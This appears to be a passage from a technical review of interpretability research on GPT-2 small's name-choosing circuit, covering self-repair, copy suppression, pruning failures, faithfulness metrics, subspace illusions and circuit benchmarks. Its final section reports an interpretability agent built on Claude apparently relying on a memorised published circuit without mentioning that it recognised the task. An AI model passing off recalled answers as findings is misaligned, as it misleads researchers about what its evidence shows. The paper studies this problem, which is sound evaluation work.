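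Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of the cancelling, but they differed between texts.

### A switch or a gradual response

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts respond all the time. They gradually changed the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from its normal value to the value from a sentence with the two names exchanged. On their scale, $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal output, −1 for the exchanged one and 0 for the midpoint. They then measured each later head's contribution to the right answer and fitted

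$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The contributions of seven of the ten later heads in the circuit changed linearly with those of the name movers. All seven had a negative $\gamma$, which means that they contributed more as the name movers contributed less. A head that switches on only after a failure would instead contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. The value of $\gamma$ was −0.89 for head 10.7, a negative name mover, and the next largest in magnitude was −0.13.

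This is good evidence for a gradual response, though not for an exactly straight line, since the researchers tested the fit only at points between those they had used to make it. They call such heads counterweights that already oppose the name movers in the intact model. That description suits head 10.7 better than the backup heads, which already help the name movers in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads together add 0.57 to the logit difference there, and 1.68 once the name movers are removed.

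### Heads that lower the right answer

In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this by what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which they can copy from the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the store sentence, it lowers the logit of "Mary" in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

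The head's weights support this account. Calculations from them show that, for 85 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a single token makes that token one of the ten whose predictions the head lowers most. When the query is the signal for predicting a token, the head matches it most strongly to that same token in 96 percent of cases.

They also reduced the head to this one function. For each word it attended to, they kept only the part of its output that lowered the model's prediction of that word, and only if the word was among the 5 percent of words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. This version preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's probabilities, but only 45 percent when measured by the size of the change in loss at each word.

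Copy suppression also produces self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to it less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the repair by later heads in this task to these two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are removed than when the name movers are copying it.

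The backup heads respond to more than how strongly the model is predicting "Mary". Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit made little difference to most backup heads' behaviour. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the output mattered slightly more than this part.

### Suppressing copies or hedging

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads hedge, making the model less confident to reduce its loss when it is wrong. Being less confident can reduce the average loss. With two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.10 if that answer is right and raises it by 2.30 if it is wrong, so the increase lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 96 percent of the time.

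McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less certain and reduces its overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. But suppressing copied words would have these effects even if training had favoured the head for another reason.

The two accounts are compatible, because copy suppression describes what the head does and hedging proposes why that is useful. Copy suppression is the more precise description, because a general hedging mechanism should also lower confident predictions of words that are not in the text, whereas head 10.7 mainly lowers predictions of words it can attend to.

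A result from a larger model also counts against hedging as the whole explanation. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, that attends only to the second mention of the giver and lowers that name's score. This helps the model choose the recipient, which is the correct answer, so the head isn't hedging against that answer being wrong.

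### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the name circuit for anything else. After one worked example, they gave the model a description such as "there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asked for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

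Path patching showed a similar sequence of steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and later heads bring information about the question to the last position. Mover heads, including some of the most important ones from the name task, then copy a colour. Of the 32 heads among the most important in at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important in both. This 78 percent overlap depends on the researchers' threshold for importance, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

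The two tasks differ mainly in how other heads direct the mover heads' attention. In the name task, inhibition heads direct it away from the wrong name. In the colour task, three other heads direct it towards the right object, while the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one.

The researchers then adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved more as it does in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap in heads, because two tasks could involve the same heads for different reasons.

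### Reading a head's functions from its weights

Tracing a circuit shows what a head does on one kind of sentence. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, instead calculate from the weights how a head would affect every output word after attending to any given word:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Here $E$ turns words into vectors, $W_{VO}$ is the head's value-output matrix and $U$ turns vectors into logits. The test for a function, such as naming a country's capital, uses pairs like France and Paris and measures how often the second word is among the highest-scoring words for the first. A head counts as having the function if this happens for at least 15 percent of the pairs, so it can have several functions.

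They tested 20 such relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B. In one experiment, removing the heads with the highest scores for copying names lowered accuracy on that task from 100 to 24 percent, while accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90 percent. Removing random heads had no effect on name copying.

The method recovered heads from earlier circuit studies and found others with similar functions that those studies had missed. Smaller models tended to combine more functions in one head, so "name mover" may describe only one of the things such a head can do. The weights in $M$ show what a head writes after attending to a word, but not when it attends to that word, so a head with the right function may play no part in a particular sentence.

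The label "backup" likewise describes the role of these name movers only in the store sentence. Rushing and Nanda report that they also move names in ordinary text, without any ablation.

### What fails when weights are removed

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30, 50 or 70 percent of the heads or MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, chosen by weight size or at random. They did not retrain the model afterwards. The table shows the results at 30 percent.

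| What they removed | Model prefers the right name | Name movers' direct contribution, compared with the intact model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 100% | 11.5 |
| Heads with small query weights | 51.4% | 9.2% | 23.4 |
| Random heads | 36.4% | −8.9% | 140.1 |
| Neurons selected by weight size | 17.7% | −30.8% | 74.6 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | −8.5% | 102.1 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, so lower is better. Removing random heads raised perplexity more than removing neurons by size, but the model with neurons removed chose the wrong name far more often.

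Many of the heads that write the answer have small query weights. Removing the half of all heads with the smallest query weights eliminated the direct contribution of the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers, and the model then performed at chance.

Removing neurons leaves all 26 heads in place but changes their input. In the model with only 17.7 percent accuracy, name mover 9.6 put 65 percent of its attention on the giver and 5 percent on the recipient. The backup heads also promoted the wrong name, so having spare heads for the last step helps little when the signal that directs them is wrong.

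The connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers weakened in all 12 pruned models. With 30 percent of neurons removed at random, it was the only one of four tested connections to weaken, so it is the best candidate for the first part to fail. The order of failure remains uncertain because even the lightest pruning reduced performance to chance or below. Pruning in smaller steps, starting at a few percent, would show the order more clearly.

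It is also unclear why removing neurons reversed the answer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but they describe their method as removing those with the smallest.

### Why training produces spare heads

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the model to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it might still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, but the models also differ in other ways. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

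Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair of name mover head 9.9 increased as they trained GPT-2 small further on the name task. They suspect that dropout and the strengthening of the circuit caused the increase, but they did not separate the two effects.

Backup heads may also arise because a model has to learn many tasks. Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would select for perfect duplicates, but heads that behave differently across all text could look redundant on one type of sentence. The eight backup heads behave differently from one another and also operate in other texts, which fits this explanation. None of these studies tested it by varying the number of tasks in training.

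Redundancy could also arise because heads learn in parallel. If two heads add $a$ and $b$ to the logit difference, and only the two names compete, the loss and its slopes are

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a+b}}$$

Training updates both heads equally strongly, and the loss doesn't favour concentrating the work in one of them. This could explain why there are several name movers, but not why some heads contribute little until others fail. This explanation also hasn't been tested directly. Researchers could test it by supplying one working name mover from the start of training, as Singh and colleagues did with parts of an induction head, and checking whether others still form.

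Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis could explain why backup heads hold back. It proposes that each layer improves on a draft of the answer, and that a head that has done a job also leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing the head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports the idea that both kinds of head respond to the same cue. The hypothesis doesn't seem to cover every step, since they saw no sign of self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

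## Tests of whether a traced circuit is the real mechanism

The account of how GPT-2 small completes the store sentence includes a claim about location, that 26 attention heads are responsible for most of the behavior, and a claim about the algorithm, that these heads detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it. Readers may also assume uniqueness, that no other circuit or algorithm fits the evidence equally well. A problem with one of these claims need not affect the others. For example, self-repair mainly affects claims about location, because it can hide heads that matter.

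### How the scoring method changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got results from below 0 to above 100 percent. A score below 0 means the circuit assigns a higher logit to the giver's name than to the recipient's, and a score above 100 percent means it favours the recipient by a larger margin than the full model does.

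| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to disable | Whole heads | Single connections | Much higher |
| What to insert instead | Averages over three-name sentences | States from one such sentence | Lower, clearly so only for whole heads |
| Token positions | Treated separately | Not distinguished | Lower |
| Sentences behind each average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
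| Order of calculation | Average first, then take the percentage | Percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions. The version of the test that most closely matches this description gave a median score well over 100 percent.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the logit difference varies between sentences. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138 percent.

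Real scores for single sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit can match the model on average while being too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. If everything outside the circuit is replaced with averages over three-name sentences, the circuit only has to choose the name, but if zeros are used instead, it also has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. A list of heads is therefore "the circuit" only for a particular way of disabling everything else, which undermines claims about where the mechanism is. Miller and colleagues suggest that another method could also have led Wang and colleagues to a different algorithm, but they did not test this by repeating the search in GPT-2 small.

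### Sentences in which both names repeat

The published algorithm gives no answer when both names repeat, but Wang and colleagues found that the full model still usually chose the recipient. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on such sentences as well, using 200 sentences of each type.

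| Added before John gives Mary the drink | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary was happy." | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model on sentences that repeat both "John" and "Mary", even though the circuit's supposed algorithm can't solve them. This happened because the test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, and the published circuit detects repetition only at the second "John". The averaging removes the signal that "Mary" was also repeated, leaving only "John" to suppress.

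Attention patterns support this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary". The circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, or 77 percent of the model's. For the longer version, restoring 20 connections brought the circuit's logit difference to 79 percent of the model's. All 26 heads took part again, and path patching found no new name movers. These results support the claim about location fairly well, but the circuits were extensions of the old one and still fail to reproduce more than a fifth of the model's logit difference.

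The description of the algorithm is inaccurate. The heads seem to signal the repetition of either name, and the answer depends on how strongly each signal suppresses its name. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly. Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when the recipient is named first. Nainani and colleagues did not determine how the rest of the decision is made.

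### The subspace illusion

When researchers swap only one learned direction of a state, the swap can change the output as expected even in a part of the model that normally has nothing to do with the task. A successful swap can therefore mislead them about where the mechanism is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose part of a model has a state $h$ made up of two numbers. The first is 1 when the recipient's name comes first and −1 when the giver's does, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is always 0, but if it changed, later parts would add three times its value to the logit of the wrong name. This part of the model therefore has no effect on which name the model chooses.

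Swapping along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the state to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the state from the other sentence. Let $h = (-1, 0)$, $h' = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, the diagonal. The difference in brackets is 1.41, so the new state is $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$.

| What is swapped | New state | Added to the wrong name's logit |
|---|---|---|
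| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 3 |

The diagonal direction combines two components of the model's activations. One varies between sentences but has no effect on the output, while the other stays constant but could affect the output if it changed. Swapping the value along the diagonal between two sentences changes both components, which produces a state that neither sentence produces on its own. The model then prefers the wrong name more strongly.

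Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the MLP of layer 8 in GPT-2 small. This MLP turns the activity of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the two names, then compared it with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. Values above 100 percent mean the average preference reversed.

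| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction, minus its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the component that the output weights map to zero, and for the residual-stream direction it is the component that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction barely needed its disconnected part. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, the researchers found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect. A successful swap therefore doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

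They recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, because everything that earlier components write at a position passes through it, and checking which components write and read the direction. The S-inhibition heads write along the residual-stream direction, which is close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention.

### What remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation.

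Wu and colleagues use a small network from Makelov and colleagues' original paper as their example. For an input $x$, its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the one that carries the signal. Copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Wu and colleagues then remove the part of the third number's direction that the output ignores, and calculate an output of only 1.8.

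That result depends on the length of the direction. The part that remains has a length of 0.45, which they don't rescale. Rescaling it to 1, as in an ordinary swap, makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this network it closes the gap. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory here also gives 5 after the same steps, so we can't tell from this network whether the test works.

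A more serious objection is about what counts as a part of the model. In the two-number example, swapping along the other diagonal adds −3 to the wrong name's logit, so one could say that the state contains two active signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically valid but consider it unlikely for real models, because the same cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two heads that communicate. Their argument assumes that MLPs and heads are meaningful units, which they defend by pointing to the different jobs these components do in known circuits.

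Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that no single component has to reverse the answer, since three components with this effect could reverse it together. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might not work for other facts.

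Both groups find the name-order signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost none of it in the MLP, but they disagree about what a successful swap along a learned direction proves.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also find that, in general, when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. In the example, 3 and −3 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. This also happens in the residual stream, where the learned direction scored 141 percent and the whole state 124. Researchers who follow the advice about where to search therefore still need to compare a direction with the whole state.

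*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that interventions often push states outside their normal range, sometimes harmlessly. It uses cases with known answers to test methods for detecting when this does harm.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass the test, even if every swap is sound. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

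There are several ways to compute XOR. One method checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and returns true if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check succeeds. When both inputs are true, both checks succeed in the first method and neither does in the second, so the methods have different intermediate steps even though they always give the same answer.

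The researchers approached the network from both directions. They first looked for parts of it that compute XOR on their own and then tried to interpret the neurons. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found:

- several circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly,
- several consistent interpretations of a single circuit,
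- more than one algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, and
- several places in the network where the same algorithm fitted perfectly.

This result directly undermines the claim that an explanation is unique. It also weakens claims about location and algorithm that rest only on a perfect score, since incompatible claims can get the same score. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which rule out few explanations. Language models have far more inputs to test, but also far more components to combine, so the result doesn't show how many explanations would fit the store sentence.

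Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. For some purposes, an explanation may be enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people change it. Researchers who want the one true mechanism would need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers usually choose the circuit with the highest faithfulness when several are available. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this picks the right one. It compared circuits of equal size, so that none could score higher by containing more of the model.

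They started from published circuits, including one with 963 connections for the store sentence, and replaced anywhere from one connection to 75 percent of the connections with others. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness, here the similarity between its output probabilities and the full model's. They also measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new sentences, including when the model was wrong. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one that agreed with the model more often had the lower faithfulness.

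They also compared circuits found by four automatic search methods, including EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three ways of replacing signals outside the circuit.

| Circuits compared | States from another sentence | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published name circuit and an edited version | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
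| Two edited versions of the name circuit | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Two EAP-IG circuits, over four tasks | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

Many of these mistakes were small. With states from another sentence, the misranked EAP-IG circuits differed in agreement by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That is about 3 of the 300 test runs (100 sentences with three replacements each), so chance could explain some cases. The mistakes were larger when the researchers used averages to compare the published name circuit with edited versions. The wrongly preferred circuit was then worse by an average of 6.6 points.

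The measure of agreement is limited too, because it always used states from another sentence and so also measures how a circuit behaves in altered surroundings. The higher rates for averages and zeros may partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods, as in the experiments by Miller and colleagues.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to these altered surroundings, because components inside a circuit still receive replaced signals from outside it. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and each correction also held on new sentences. In 60 pairs, restoring signals to about 5 percent of the eligible components was enough. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and that many attempts might also reverse some correct rankings. The experiment shows that surrounding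 signals can decide which circuit scores higher, but not how often they cause misrankings.

These findings mainly concern location. A search can find a better set of connections and still lose it when researchers choose by score.

### Models with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid part of this uncertainty by using models whose circuits people built in. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One connection in that model carries only information about position.

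An earlier study counted that connection as part of the correct circuit because replacing it with zeros destroys the position information it carries. But the study's search methods inserted states from another text, where the positions are the same. Replacing the connection this way made no difference, so the methods left it out, which looked like a mistake. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three methods to work on connections and compared the results with the circuit that is correct for this kind of replacement. All three methods then recovered it perfectly, as they did in a second Tracr model.

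InterpBench provides small models trained to contain a specified circuit. Geng and colleagues ran the four search methods on ten of these models and on the store sentence in GPT-2 small. The table shows how often the resulting circuits matched the full model on new inputs.

| Circuit | Store sentence | Range over ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Published or built in | 99.0% | 97.3–100% |
| EAP | 90.5% | 25.8–99.7% |
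| EAP-IG | 98.1% | 99.7–100% |
| ACDC | 94.7% | 96.6–99.4% |
| Edge-SP | 85.6% | 93.9–100% |

EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. EAP-IG had the highest average agreement of the four methods on the store sentence and on every InterpBench task, but other methods did better on the three other tasks with published circuits.

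High agreement with the model doesn't prove that a method found the built-in circuit, or that only one circuit agrees this well. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the EAP-IG circuits agreed with the model more often than the built-in circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. Thirty runs on each task produced between 25 and 30 different circuits, at most one of which can be identical to the built-in one.

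Other benchmarks test whether a method can find a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. MIB tests both this and the search for circuits. On CausalGym, an older benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the excess effect that DAS is trained to produce, not to finding better locations. At some places inside the network, DAS had an effect where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Ranking methods by the size of their effect can therefore reward a method for pointing to the wrong location.

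### AI agents that explain circuits

Researchers have begun to use AI agents for some of this work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. They gave it the components of a published circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could examine attention patterns, patch activations, write new test sentences and revise its hypotheses. It used tools about 14 times per component.

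The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, including those for the store sentence in GPT-2 small and Pythia and the box circuit in Llama-7B. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did when given a fixed set of results and answering in one step.

Such a match may not show that the agent discovered anything. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without any experiments, it listed the main types of heads with their layer and head numbers, including the three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads. The only clear errors in the lists printed in the paper are two extra duplicate-token heads. Claude didn't recall the study of the box circuit, but it guessed a similar algorithm.

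This was hard to notice during the experiments because Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, rarely used the published terms and still made mistakes. To measure how much Claude relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, and then fell sharply.

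The fall in accuracy with shuffled results shows that Claude did not simply recite the circuit. But shuffled results can contradict what Claude remembers, so they may lower its accuracy even if it normally relies on memory. The steady accuracy with less noise is equally ambiguous, because Claude could have either recognised the pattern through the noise or remembered the answer.

Because of memorisation, an agent's agreement with the published account isn't independent evidence for the algorithm, though the account may still be correct. The agreement adds no evidence about location either, because the researchers supplied the list of components.

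The published labels for heads can also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 in a Pythia model a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. Some value fetcher heads in the box circuit didn't consistently fit their description either. These cases weaken claims about the algorithm, since a head can matter for a task without doing what its label suggests.

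Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For pairs of heads, they swapped the query-key weights and the output-value weights separately, then calculated whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups scored 0.02 to 0.21 on five tasks, random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged −0.13 to 0.07.

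The published groups therefore reflect real similarities, but the heads within a group are far from interchangeable. Some may have different functions despite sharing a label. Others may have the same function but use signals that point in different directions, in which case swapping their weights would disrupt the model even though the label is correct.
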